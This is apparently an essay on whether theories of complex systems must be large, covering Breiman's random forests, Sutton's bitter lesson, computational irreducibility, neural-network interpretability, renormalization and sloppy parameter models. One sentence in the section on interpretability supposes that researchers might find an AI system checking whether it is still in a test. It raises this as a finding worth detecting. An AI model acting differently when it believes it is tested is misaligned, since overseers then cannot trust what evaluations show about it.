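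Breiman also argued that accuracy usually requires complexity, which he called the Occam dilemma. A single decision tree is easy to read. A random forest is a collection of perhaps a hundred trees, each grown with some randomness, that vote on the answer, and nobody can follow how they reach it. The forest made fewer errors than the single tree on all ten data sets he tried. The error rate fell from 12.4 to 3.4 percent for recognising printed letters, but only from 25.3 to 24.2 percent for diagnosing diabetes. He advised getting accurate predictions first and trying to understand them afterwards.

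One of Breiman's examples used data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 variables for each. Predicting that every patient survives gives an error of 20.6 percent. Logistic regression, the standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes, had an error of 17.4 percent, and a random forest had 12.3 percent. To find out which variables the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among the patients and measured how much the error rose. It rose most for variables 12 and 17, which were close substitutes for each other. The logistic regression's coefficients had suggested that variables 7 and 11 were the most important.

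Breiman concluded that a more accurate model gives more reliable information about nature, even if nobody can understand the model. But he also reported that a logistic regression on variable 12 alone had an error of 15.7 percent. That was lower than the error of the regression on all 19 variables, and the one-variable model misclassified only about five more patients than the forest. So the forest was useful for finding a small theory, but it is less clear that the forest was itself a much better theory.

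Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts the Rashomon effect but rejects the Occam dilemma. If a great many different models are about equally accurate, there is a good chance that some are simple, and modern computers can search for those. Breiman compared forests with trees grown one split at a time, a method that rarely produces the best tree of a given size.

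### Language as a long list

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) that theories of language may have to be large. They pointed out that even an informal, incomplete grammar of English fills more than 1,700 pages. If elegant theories of language don't exist, they said, researchers should stop trying to write them and use data instead.

The successful programs of the time worked largely by memorising. An n-gram model, for example, stores how often each short sequence of words occurs. To estimate the probability that "tea" comes after "a nice cup of", it divides one count by another:

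$$P(\text{tea} \mid \text{a nice cup of}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{a nice cup of tea})}{\text{count}(\text{a nice cup of})}$$

Google had released counts of word sequences up to five words long, taken from a trillion words of web text. Halevy and colleagues report that simple models with a great deal of data invariably beat elaborate models with less. Translation programs consisted mostly of huge tables of matching phrases, and engineers added general rules only where the rules helped, such as for dates and numbers.

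Their explanation was that language consists largely of events that are individually rare but collectively common. Omitting any one odd phrase barely weakens a theory, but omitting all of them weakens it a lot. They also thought that people make only a finite number of distinctions in practice, so a billion examples may come close to covering what a task requires. In an experiment they cited, a program filled holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. The results were poor when it had thousands of photographs to draw on and quite good when it had millions.

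Halevy and colleagues were right about the value of data and large models, but they expected too little from general patterns. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows $10^{25}$ sequences of five words, and a trillion-word text can contain at most $10^{12}$ of them, so a table of counts omits nearly all the possible sequences, and their probabilities have to be guessed. Neural networks have since replaced the tables, because what a network learns from one phrase also affects its predictions for similar phrases. Networks do this by using abstract numerical representations of words, although Halevy and colleagues had warned that abstract representations are hard to learn and tend to lose information.

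### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton (2019) drew a broader conclusion from seventy years of AI research. He argued that general methods eventually overtake programs that researchers build their own knowledge into. Adding this knowledge improves a program quickly, but it tends to complicate the program in ways that make it less able to benefit from extra computation, and the cost of computation falls exponentially.

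His examples come from chess, Go, speech and vision. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie describes having the same experience. He spent months designing specialised network architectures, and in 2021 a simpler system with far more training computation surpassed them. He adds that Hans Moravec had published the basic idea in 1976.

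Sutton infers that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or symmetries. He argues that they should build in only search and learning, the methods that can discover such things. This distinction between contents and methods closely resembles Linehan's division between vast weights and a compact architecture.

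However, Sutton's evidence is about which programs perform best, and a program can use a lot of computation without containing a large theory. The rules of chess fit on a page, and the 1997 program used most of its computation to work out their consequences. The best programs also still contain some human knowledge. Sutton mentions that modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image. Engineers who use it are assuming that a cat looks much the same on the left of a picture as on the right.

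Describing a trained language model by how it was trained also does little to shorten the description. The training program might run to only a few thousand lines, but the description would have to include the training text too, and that text is usually longer than the weights.

### Systems with a history

None of these writers explains why short theories work for some systems and not for others. Loeb (2017), in *Simplistic Theories for Complex Phenomena*, suggests an explanation for biological systems. Early organisms evolved a few basic mechanisms, such as protein filaments that slide past each other to produce movement, and their descendants survived by adding many refinements. Biologists who discover a basic mechanism then try to use it to explain the refinements too, but it can't. Loeb says that experiments have falsified several simple theories of the nervous system, and that supporters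 of these theories have revived them with awkward additions.

Even so, he doesn't recommend billion-parameter models. He wants researchers to begin, as the neuroscientist David Marr proposed, by asking what the nervous system has to compute, then what procedure it uses, and finally how neurons carry it out. He expects most theories built this way to fail badly, as he says Marr's theory of vision did.

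Languages also accumulate arbitrary detail. Nothing about dogs makes "dog" the right word for them, so a theory of English has to list it, along with many thousands of other words. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) roughly estimated the total in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*. Most of the 1.5 megabytes is for what words mean, and very little is for grammar. This is much too long for a compact theory, but it is more than ten thousand times smaller than a language model with ten billion parameters, which takes up about 20 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter. (The comparison is a little unfair, because the model also stores many facts about the world.) So the argument from history supports theories that are too long to hold in mind, but still far smaller than models with billions of parameters.

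The philosopher Eric Winsberg points out in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor* that Newton could predict a planet's orbit without tracking its atoms, because the fine detail averages out at that scale. He contrasts this with a protein, whose shape depends on individual atoms, the bonds between them and the surrounding fluid, which all matter at roughly the same scale. This seems the most useful of the explanations, because one can check for each system whether the fine detail averages out.

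When the true theory is large, people may have too little data to learn it. Language models train on trillions of words, but official quarterly figures for the American economy begin in 1947, which gives forecasters just over 300 values of national output. People also change their behaviour when policies change, so the older values may describe an economy that no longer exists. With so few data, economists may well predict better with a small, false model than with a large one, even if Linehan is right that the best theory of an economy is large.

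### The counting argument

There is a mathematical argument that most things have no short description. Treat the complete record of a system as a string of $n$ binary digits, and treat a theory as a program that outputs the string. There are $2^n$ such strings. The number of programs shorter than $n - c$ bits is at most

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{n-c-1} = 2^{n-c} - 1$$

Each program outputs at most one string, so among strings of any given length, fewer than one in $2^c$ can be produced by a program more than $c$ bits shorter than the string. For example, among strings a billion bits long, fewer than one in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

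But real-world strings aren't chosen at random. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had people guess the next letter of a text and estimated that printed English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, compared with about 4.75 bits if letters and spaces were chosen at random. English text is therefore highly compressible, and the counting argument doesn't show how much further it could be compressed.

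The argument also conflates the length of a record with the length of a theory. Only 5 of the 474 bits that encoded the bent coin's tosses in the previous section gave its frequency of heads. The rest recorded which tosses came up heads, and nobody would want a theory to include that. To show that a theory must be long, one has to show that much of the information in the record would also help describe the next one. The meanings of words would help, because they recur in every text, but the exact order of yesterday's share trades probably wouldn't.

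No one can prove that a particular theory is the shortest possible, either. The digits of π pass the usual tests for randomness, but a short program prints them. Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any consistent set of axioms has a limit, and that no one can use the axioms to prove that a particular string is more complex than that limit. The limit is roughly the length of a program that lists everything the axioms imply, which for ordinary mathematics is tiny compared with a billion parameters. People can therefore refute Linehan's claim about the minimum size of a theory by finding a shorter theory, but they can't prove the claim.

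### Computational irreducibility

The second formal argument, from the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram, concerns how much computation is needed to predict a system whose rules are already known. Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if no method can predict its behavior with substantially less computation than the system itself performs.

His standard examples are cellular automata. A row of cells starts out white except for one black cell in the middle, and a fixed rule updates all the cells at once at each step. Under Wolfram's rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. This system has a shortcut for finding a cell's colour without running all the steps. After $t$ steps, every second cell within $t$ cells of the middle is white. If the others are numbered $k = 0, 1, \dots, t$ from the left, cell $k$ is black exactly when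 the binomial coefficient $\binom{t}{k}$ is odd. This happens exactly when $t$, written in binary, has a 1 in every position where $k$ has one. Finding a cell's colour at step one million therefore takes a comparison of only 20 binary digits.

Rule 30 is hardly more complicated. A cell becomes black if exactly one of two conditions held: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour was black. The middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no known pattern. The only known way to get its colour at step one million is, in essence, to run the rule, which takes hundreds of billions of updates. Wolfram has offered a prize for a proof that no real shortcut exists, but the irreducibility of this sequence is still a conjecture.

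An irreducible system can have a small theory, though people sometimes cite irreducibility as a reason why theories must be large. Rule 30's complete theory takes one sentence to state, and a very short program produces the first million colours of its middle cell, even though they look random. Irreducibility makes calculations long, whereas the counting argument concerns how long descriptions must be. If anything, rule 30 should encourage people who look for compact theories, because it shows how messy the output of a simple rule can look, though it gives them less reason to expect quick predictions.

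Irreducibility also concerns the exact state of a system, and a shortcut can sometimes answer a less precise question. Counts so far suggest that the middle cell of rule 30 is black about half the time, which is a modest but valid prediction. Physicists have found that some automata thought to be irreducible follow simple, predictable rules once one groups their cells into blocks.

### Are neural networks irreducible?

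Park (2022), in *The limited upside of interpretability*, applies irreducibility to advanced AI. He starts from Beckage and colleagues' argument that ecosystems are often irreducible because nobody can list in advance the features of an environment that will matter to a species, the interactions between species are complex, and organisms create new conditions. Park thinks the same factors will probably apply to a very capable AI system acting in the world. If so, the most efficient way to predict its behaviour is to run it in the exact environment where it will act, and studying its circuits offers no shortcut.

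He cites the Human Brain Project as a warning. He says it set out to build a causally accurate model of a brain at a cost of 1.6 billion dollars, and he blames its failure on irreducibility. But the critics he quotes pointed to ordinary reasons for a project to fail. They said that a large simulation was premature and that the project had sidelined the scientists who study thought and behaviour.

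Park accepts that rough models can make reliable predictions about irreducible systems, but says these predictions will be limited in scope. For example, ecologists can roughly predict a forest's overall composition, but not which species of tree will fill a particular gap. A reader of his post replied that limited predictions may be the important ones. Nobody can predict the individual moves of AlphaZero, a program that plays chess far better than people, but anyone who roughly knows how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, someone might discover that an AI system checks whether it is still in a test, which would be important to know even if they couldn't predict any particular action. Park agreed that this might be possible but remained somewhat pessimistic.

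Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, reaches a similar view from economics in Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*. He calls neural networks emergent orders, a term for organised systems that nobody designed, such as markets. Training searches a vast space of possibilities for whatever works, whether or not people can make sense of the result. Ball says such orders can be described as computationally irreducible. He quotes Wolfram's suggestion that forcing networks to be understandable would cut them off from irreducible processes and make them less capable. Ball therefore warns regulators not to expect perfect explanations, although he thinks engineers will make networks fairly, perhaps even very, predictable.

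The inference from "emergent" to "irreducible" is weak. Crystals are among Ball's examples of emergent order, and a crystal's structure is a small arrangement of atoms, repeated. Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out whether it is more like a crystal or more like rule 30.

Both arguments also seem to rest on a mistaken idea of what an explanation of a network is for. Researchers want statements that hold for many inputs. They don't need a shortcut for a single input, because running the network on it takes little compute. Similarly, nobody can write down all the digits of the product of two large numbers without doing about as much work as multiplying them, but a schoolchild can understand long multiplication completely and tell at once whether the product will be even. Park's argument is stronger for a system that acts over weeks in a changing environment, because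 the environment is as hard to predict as the network.

### Does a huge model explain anything?

Linehan's second claim was that a large language model is a theory in every sense that matters. The physicist David Deutsch gives a reason to doubt this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that a good explanation is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. In a Greek myth, winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld. One could replace the goddess, the daughter or the grief, and the myth would still account for winter every year. The real explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, and if its details were changed, it would no longer account for the seasons. The tilt also implies that Australia has summer while Greece has winter, which the myth does not.

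Deutsch's criterion resembles parsimony by constraints, and a long theory could satisfy it, but trained networks mostly don't. Breiman trained one small network 100 times on the same data from different starting weights. He got 32 distinct solutions that were about equally accurate, and each gave a different picture of the data. One can also reorder the units in a layer, together with their weights, without changing any output, but this is weaker evidence because a defender can dismiss it as relabelling.

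Linehan himself mentions Deutsch and suggests that the compact architecture might be the good explanation. It might explain how learning is possible, but an architecture that can learn any complex system can't explain why a particular economy went into recession, because it would have learned a different economy just as readily.

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2021), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that neuroscientists face a trade-off between prediction and understanding. One of her cases is the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. In an older, simple model, each neuron has a preferred direction and fires most when the arm moves that way. Adding up the preferred directions, each weighted by how strongly its neuron is firing, gives an arrow called the population vector, which points roughly where the arm will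 go. Neural networks predict the movement more accurately from the same recordings, but they are harder to understand. Chirimuuta holds that an idealised model can provide understanding without being literally true. Loeb would object, since the population vector is on his list of theories that have "no physical existence in the nervous system".

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that understanding is limited by link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject, rather than by the model's complexity. For example, doctors already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs can add to their understanding. A network that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces is just as opaque, but there is little independent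 evidence for the biological explanation its makers proposed, and it might be responding to grooming or pose. Simple models have the same problem. A two-rule model of housing segregation is transparent, but showing that segregation arises that way still takes evidence from real cities.

Sullivan is right that a transparent model without such evidence explains nothing about the world, but an opaque model with good evidence doesn't necessarily explain much. In *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (2022), Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart accept her claim for a weak kind of understanding, but argue that explaining why something happens requires knowing more about how the network gets its answer. For instance, the skin cancer network may confirm that appearance is informative, but a doctor still won't learn from its classification of a mole which features matter or why.

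In *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, Barnaby Crook and Lena Kästner reply to worries like Chirimuuta's. They agree that networks are hard to understand, but deny that a more predictive model must provide less understanding of the brain. Neuroscientists can use a network alongside their other methods, and it may reveal things about the brain that those methods miss. In a small example from medicine, a random forest led Breiman to two variables in the hepatitis data that logistic regression had overlooked. But he had to run further tests to extract that finding from the forest, and he could state it in a sentence.

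## The case that simple laws emerge when detail is ignored

A roomful of air has far more parts than an economy, but a short law describes its pressure. According to *Prediction* (2010), an office contains about $10^{25}$ molecules, and each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. But if each molecule is equally likely to be in either half of the room, the number in the left half typically varies by only about one part in three trillion.

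Many physicists think that other complex systems also have complicated parts but simple averages. If so, a model that describes only the whole may need very few parameters, even if tracking every part would take the billions that Linehan expects. Whether such a small model is enough depends on the question and on whether the details cancel out.

### Two walkers

Two people walk at random along a line of numbered paving stones, starting from stone 0. At each step, the restless walker moves one stone left or right with equal chance. The lazy walker stays put with probability 3/4, and otherwise moves two stones left or right with equal chance. The walkers have no possible step in common, but their steps have the same average, 0, and the same variance, which is $1^2 \times 1 = 1$ for the restless walker and $2^2 \times \frac14 = 1$ for the lazy one.

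The variances of independent steps add up, so after 1,000 steps each walker's position has a variance of 1,000 and a standard deviation of about 32 stones. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent steps with finite variance approximately follows a bell curve, whatever the distribution of each step. Each walker has about a 70 percent chance of being within 32 stones of the start.

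Excess kurtosis, which compares the tails of a distribution with those of a bell curve, shows how quickly the difference between the two walkers fades. It is zero for a bell curve, −2 for one step of the restless walker, and 1 for one step of the lazy walker. Adding $n$ independent steps divides it by $n$, so after 1,000 steps the values are −0.002 and 0.001. An observer would need to record more than 20 million walks of each kind to detect this difference reliably.

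However, this holds only if the observer is too far away to make out individual stones. Up close, one look after an odd number of steps is enough to tell the walkers apart, because the restless walker is then on an odd-numbered stone and the lazy walker is always on an even one.

### Renormalization and universality

Physicists use a procedure called renormalization to study how details fade. For the walkers, they replace each pair of steps with one step equal to their sum, then measure distance in units $\sqrt2$ times as long, so that the typical step looks as big as before. This multiplies the mean of a step by $\sqrt2$ and leaves the variance unchanged. It divides the skewness, a measure of how lopsided the steps are, by $\sqrt2$, and halves the excess kurtosis. Repeating the procedure ten times combines 1,024 steps into one.

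A parameter is relevant if it grows under this procedure, irrelevant if it shrinks and marginal if it stays the same. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) explains that for a random walk, the drift (the mean step) is relevant, the diffusion constant (how fast the walkers spread out) is marginal, and everything else is irrelevant. The bell curve centred on zero is a fixed point because the procedure leaves it unchanged.

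Renormalization is more useful when the parts of a system influence each other. The standard example is the Ising model of a magnet, in which each atom has a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). Each pair of neighbouring spins contributes a factor of $e^{K}$ if they agree and $e^{-K}$ if they disagree, and the probability of an arrangement is proportional to the product of these factors. The strength of the coupling between neighbours, $K$, falls as the temperature rises.

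Suppose that the atoms form a long row, and we want to ignore every second one. We add up the contributions from both directions of an ignored spin $s$, which sits between $s_1$ and $s_3$:

$$\sum_{s=\pm1} e^{Ks(s_1+s_3)} = 2\cosh\left(K(s_1+s_3)\right)$$

This equals $2\cosh 2K$ if $s_1$ and $s_3$ agree and 2 if they disagree. The remaining spins therefore behave like a new Ising row with a coupling $K'$, where $e^{2K'} = \cosh 2K$. Repeating the step reduces a coupling of 1 to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and then 0.01. After four steps, the remaining spins are 16 places apart in the original row and almost independent. A single row of atoms never becomes a magnet above absolute zero.

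In a flat grid of atoms the calculation is harder, because ignoring some spins creates new couplings between more distant ones. Above a critical temperature, the coupling shrinks towards zero, as in the row. Below it, the coupling grows and most of the spins line up. At the critical temperature, the grid looks statistically the same at every scale, with patches of agreeing spins of all sizes. Near this point only two parameters are relevant, the temperature and the external magnetic field. A weak extra coupling between second neighbours changes the critical temperature but has no other effect on the large-scale pattern.

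Systems made of different materials can therefore share the same large-scale behaviour, which physicists call universality. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines a universality class as a set of systems that behave similarly despite possibly drastic physical differences. For example, water and its vapour become indistinguishable at a critical point of about 374 degrees Celsius under high pressure. Just below this temperature, the difference between their densities is proportional to the temperature gap from the critical point raised to a power of about 0.33. The magnetisation of a three-dimensional Ising model falls to zero with the same power near its own critical temperature, although the model contains nothing that resembles a water molecule. Universality doesn't predict water's critical temperature, however, because that depends on the details of water.

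### Stiff and sloppy parameters

Nobody knows how to renormalize most models outside physics, but one can still ask which of a model's parameters affect its predictions. Suppose that a counter measures the combined radiation from two substances that start out equally radioactive and decay at different rates. In suitable units, the signal is

$$y(t) = e^{-\theta_1 t} + e^{-\theta_2 t}$$

Decay rates of 1.0 and 1.2 per hour give almost the same curve as two rates of 1.1. Both curves start at 2 and never differ by more than 0.005, whereas raising both rates by 0.1 changes the curve by up to 0.06. The measurements therefore determine the sum of the rates much better than their difference.

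The Fisher information matrix makes this exact for any model that gives probabilities to data. If $P(x \mid \theta)$ is the probability of the data $x$ when the parameters are $\theta$, its entries are

$$g_{\mu\nu} = E\left[\frac{\partial \ln P(x\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta_\mu}\,\frac{\partial \ln P(x\mid\theta)}{\partial\theta_\nu}\right]$$

where $E$ is the average over the data that the model would produce. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of parameters, such as the sum of the two rates, and its eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures how strongly the predictions respond when that combination changes. An experimenter can typically determine the combination to within about $1/\sqrt\lambda$. An eigenvalue of 100 therefore means an uncertainty of 0.1, and an eigenvalue of 0.0001 means an uncertainty of 100. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small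 ones are called sloppy. Wilson's effective dimensionality, which counts the directions that the data pin down, rests on the same idea.

Quinn and colleagues call a whole model sloppy if its eigenvalues cover several powers of ten and are spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. In many models the range is at least ten powers of ten, so it would take about ten billion times as much data to determine a very sloppy combination as accurately as the stiffest one. The eigenvalues depend on the choice of units, since expressing a rate per millisecond instead of per second changes the matrix. To avoid this problem, the researchers also measured how far the predictions can vary in each direction, and found a similar hierarchy.

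### How the hierarchy appears

Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, calculated the Fisher matrix for two models that physicists already knew how to simplify. In their diffusion model, a particle can stay where it is or hop up to three places to either side. The seven parameters are the probabilities of these outcomes. The researchers let them vary separately, so particles are created if the probabilities add up to more than one and destroyed if they add up to less.

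After one step, the number of particles at each place measures one parameter, so all seven eigenvalues are equal and the model isn't sloppy. If the particles are observed only after several steps, the eigenvalues spread apart. For a large number of steps $t$ and no average drift, the eigenvalues behave as follows.

| What the combination controls | Eigenvalue is proportional to | From 100 to 10,000 steps |
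|---|---|---|
| Creation or loss of particles | $t^{3/2}$ | 1,000 times larger |
| Drift | $t^{1/2}$ | 10 times larger |
| Diffusion constant | $t^{-1/2}$ | 10 times smaller |
| Skewness | $t^{-3/2}$ | 1,000 times smaller |
| Kurtosis | $t^{-5/2}$ | 100,000 times smaller |

The top three rows correspond to the three terms of the diffusion equation, which describes how a density $\rho$ of particles changes:

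$$\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial t} = R\rho - v\cdot\nabla\rho + D\nabla^2\rho$$

Here $R$ is the rate of creation, $v$ the drift and $D$ the diffusion constant. The diffusion constant becomes harder to measure as time passes, but skewness and kurtosis can never replace it as the main effect, because they describe the shape of a distribution that exists only if the particles spread. Machta and colleagues point out that nobody could work out the bond angle of a water molecule by watching particles diffuse in water. Once $D$ has been measured, predicting the diffusion doesn't require knowing the angle.

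Their second model was an Ising grid of 64 by 64 spins at its critical point, with 13 parameters for the magnetic field and the couplings between nearby spins. With every spin visible, two eigenvalues were large, one for the field and one for the distance from the critical temperature. The other eleven were broadly similar in size. The researchers then calculated what an observer could learn from only half of the spins, arranged like the black squares of a chessboard, then from a quarter, and so on. The two large eigenvalues hardly shrank. According to Quinn and colleagues, each halving divides the others by about two, four or eight, depending on the combination of parameters. Six halvings would divide them by between 64 and about 260,000.

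These calculations confirm something physicists already believed about diffusion and magnets, so they are mainly useful as a test of the method. Machta and colleagues also found similar hierarchies in models of cell signalling, radioactive decay and a neural network. They drew the bolder conclusion that simple theories in physics and successful predictions in other sciences have the same underlying cause. In the two physics models, they could trace the hierarchy because there was a clear gap between the scale of the parts and the scale of the observations, and they concede that many of the other models lack such a gap.

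### Finding the small model inside a large one

If a model has only a few stiff combinations of parameters, it should be possible to write a smaller model that keeps them. Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015) describe a way to do this in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*. They find the least important combination of parameters and keep changing it in the direction that affects the predictions least, until one or more parameters approach zero or infinity. At that limit the equations simplify and the model loses a parameter. They then refit the simpler model to the behaviour of the original and repeat the process.

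For example, the speed of a reaction between two enzymes A and B might be

$$\frac{k[A][B]}{K_M + [A]}$$

where the brackets are concentrations. If $K_M$ is 100 and $[A]$ is 1, dropping $[A]$ from the denominator changes the speed by only 1 percent. What remains is $(k/K_M)[A][B]$, which depends on the ratio of two parameters and no longer on each separately.

One model of how cells respond to a growth factor had 29 differential equations and 48 parameters. A reduced version with 6 equations and 12 parameters fitted the same data and made the same predictions. One of the 12 parameters was the product of four original parameters divided by the product of three others, so biologists can still see how each of those seven contributes. The reduced model fits on a page, though most people would struggle to hold it in mind.

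The reduction shows that one large model contained a simpler one, and Transtrum and colleagues expect this to be common. They mention 17 sloppy models from systems biology, which models networks of reactions in cells. A modeller can therefore make good predictions without knowing any single parameter accurately, as long as the predictions depend on the same stiff combinations of parameters as the data.

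Quinn and colleagues offer a partial explanation of why so many models are sloppy. Suppose that a model predicts a curve $y(t) = a_0 + a_1t + a_2t^2 + \dots$ in which no coefficient is larger than 1 in size. Between $t=-0.5$ and $t=0.5$, dropping every term from $t^{10}$ onwards changes the prediction by at most

$$\frac{0.5^{10}}{1-0.5} \approx 0.002$$

Every curve that a thousand-parameter model of this kind can produce is therefore within 0.002 of some polynomial with ten coefficients. Each measurement also limits the values the curve can take nearby, so later measurements add less and less information. The researchers prove more general versions of this result for models that make smooth predictions.

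This explanation makes it less impressive that sloppiness is so common. A smooth model will tend to be sloppy over a limited range whether or not it is true, and the ten coefficients needn't mean anything or remain useful outside that range. In this example, extending the range to between −0.9 and 0.9 raises the number of coefficients needed for the same guarantee from 10 to 81. Sloppiness is good evidence that a few numbers can summarise a model's behaviour under certain conditions, but showing that those numbers form a law takes further tests under new conditions.

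### Coarse-graining automata

Wolfram's cellular automata are a harder test for this view, because some of them seem to be computationally irreducible. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to coarse-grain all 256 of the simplest rules. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour according to its contents, and looked for a new rule that would correctly update the blocks. In symbols, they required

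$$C\left(f_A^{Tt}(a)\right) = f_B^{t}\left(C(a)\right)$$

where $a$ is the starting row, $f_A$ the original rule, $C$ the coarse-graining, $f_B$ the new rule and $T$ the number of original steps that make up one new step. Running the original rule and then ignoring the detail has to give the same result as ignoring the detail first and then running the new rule.

Israeli and Goldenfeld succeeded for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for instance, produces a pattern that looks random. A cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours were black, or if it was white and exactly one neighbour was black. They grouped the cells in threes and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The blocks then follow rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black. This works because, under rule 146, three black cells in a row can only come from five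 in a row on the step before. Rule 128 has a simple shortcut, since a block is black after $t$ steps of the rule exactly when it and the $t$ blocks on each side of it were black at the start.

The prediction is exact, but it captures very little of what the original cells do. A block is still black after two coarse steps only if 15 particular cells all started black, and if the starting colours are random, the probability of that is 1 in 32,768. The coarse picture therefore soon turns almost entirely white, while the original cells continue to form complicated patterns.

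Rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably irreducible, and its predictable coarse version is even less informative. The coarse version marks a block only if its five cells are white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 never produces this sequence, so all the marks vanish after one step. They also describe an irreducible automaton with a more interesting coarse version, but they built it by running rules 110 and 128 side by side in the same cells. Coarse-graining this automaton means ignoring rule 110, which had no effect on rule 128.

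Israeli and Goldenfeld couldn't coarse-grain 16 of the rules, including rule 30, whose middle column of cells has no known pattern. They didn't know whether larger blocks would have worked. Their results still show that an irreducible system can have some predictable large-scale behaviour. But that behaviour may not be what anyone wanted to predict, and Israeli and Goldenfeld note that which information is redundant depends on the chosen coarse description.

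### Why the laws of physics are short

Renormalization explains why large-scale laws can be simple even when small-scale laws are complicated. But the small-scale laws of physics are also fairly short. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (Roberts, 2021) attributes this to sparsity, meaning that only a tiny fraction of the possible interactions between the parts of the world occur.

Suppose a system has 100 spins and any group of them can interact with its own strength. There are about $2^{100}$ groups, or roughly $10^{30}$, and each needs a parameter. Learning them all would take about as many experiments as one could ever perform on the system, so the theory would be a table of past results that couldn't predict new ones. If spins interact only in pairs, the number of parameters drops to 4,950. If the spins form a square grid and interact only with their neighbours, it drops to about 200.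 If the interaction also has the same strength everywhere, the theory needs only one parameter for a grid of any size.

Roberts suggests that people found laws of this kind partly because a person can only experiment in one small region at a time. If everything interacted strongly with everything else, there would be no separate regions to experiment on. He describes this as the more speculative part of his argument. It could help explain why a preference for simple patterns has worked so well in physics, even though Wolpert's theorem shows that such a preference can't be right for every possible world.

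Interactions in economies and brains may be sparse, since most firms never trade with each other and most neurons aren't connected. But unlike the interactions in the example, they differ from place to place, so each connection may need its own parameter. Going from 200 parameters to one requires the parts to be interchangeable, as electrons are. Loeb's argument about evolution suggests that the parts of living systems often aren't interchangeable. Roberts still hopes that physicists can find simple descriptions of neural networks, because networks can learn only tasks that have some structure.

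### Do minimal models explain?

Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that a minimal model, one stripped of nearly all realistic detail, explains because there is an account of why the details don't matter for a whole class of systems. Philosophers of science often hold instead that a model explains by sharing the important features of its subject. For magnets and fluids, renormalization shows why the details don't matter. On Batterman and Rice's view, the Ising model can therefore help explain water's critical point even though it leaves out almost everything about water.

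This also addresses the worry, from Deutsch's criterion, that an explanation is bad if its details are easy to change. One can change many details of the Ising model without affecting its behaviour near the critical point, but this explanation, unlike the Demeter myth, shows exactly which changes are harmless.

*Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation* (2018) objects that renormalization alone can't answer the questions Batterman and Rice want it to. This seems partly right. Renormalization shows what follows from a mathematical description of a fluid, but experiments are still needed to show that real water fits the description. The problem is worse in fields where nobody has done the equivalent calculation. An economist who says the details missing from a toy market model are irrelevant is making the kind of claim that physicists have had to prove case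 by case.

### When the detail is what one needs

Whether a model is sloppy depends on what people measure. Quinn and colleagues write that many systems with a sloppy description would not be sloppy if observed at a suitable microscopic scale. Neither the diffusion model nor the Ising model was sloppy at that scale, and Machta and colleagues say that models in systems biology are sloppy only when researchers fit them to collective behaviour. The claim that "the details don't matter" therefore always applies to particular measurements, and it also depends on the precision required. The standard model of the early universe is sloppy, but astronomers have measured the leftover radiation from that period accurately enough to determine all of the model's parameters.

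A law about averages also doesn't determine individual cases. The bell curve gives the chance that the restless walker is within 32 stones of the start after 1,000 steps, but not her actual position. It can therefore be used to predict how quickly a crowd of such walkers disperses, but not to find a particular walker.

Even the average can be hard to predict if the parts move together. If the spending of each of $N$ households has variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between any two of them is $r$, the variance of their average spending is

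$$\sigma^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{N}\right)$$

The average over a million independent households has a standard deviation of $0.001\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation for one household. If the correlation between each pair of households is 0.01, the average has a standard deviation of about $0.1\sigma$, the same as for 100 independent households, and adding more households barely reduces it. A simple law might still exist if one could measure whatever moves the households together, such as news about jobs, and include it as a variable.

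Rare, very large events cause a different problem. The bell curve no longer applies if a walker occasionally makes leaps so large that the variance of a step is infinite. For example, when the chance of a leap longer than $x$ falls as $x^{-1.5}$, the longest leap is typically comparable to the walker's distance from the start, however many steps she takes. Predicting her position then requires knowing about that leap.

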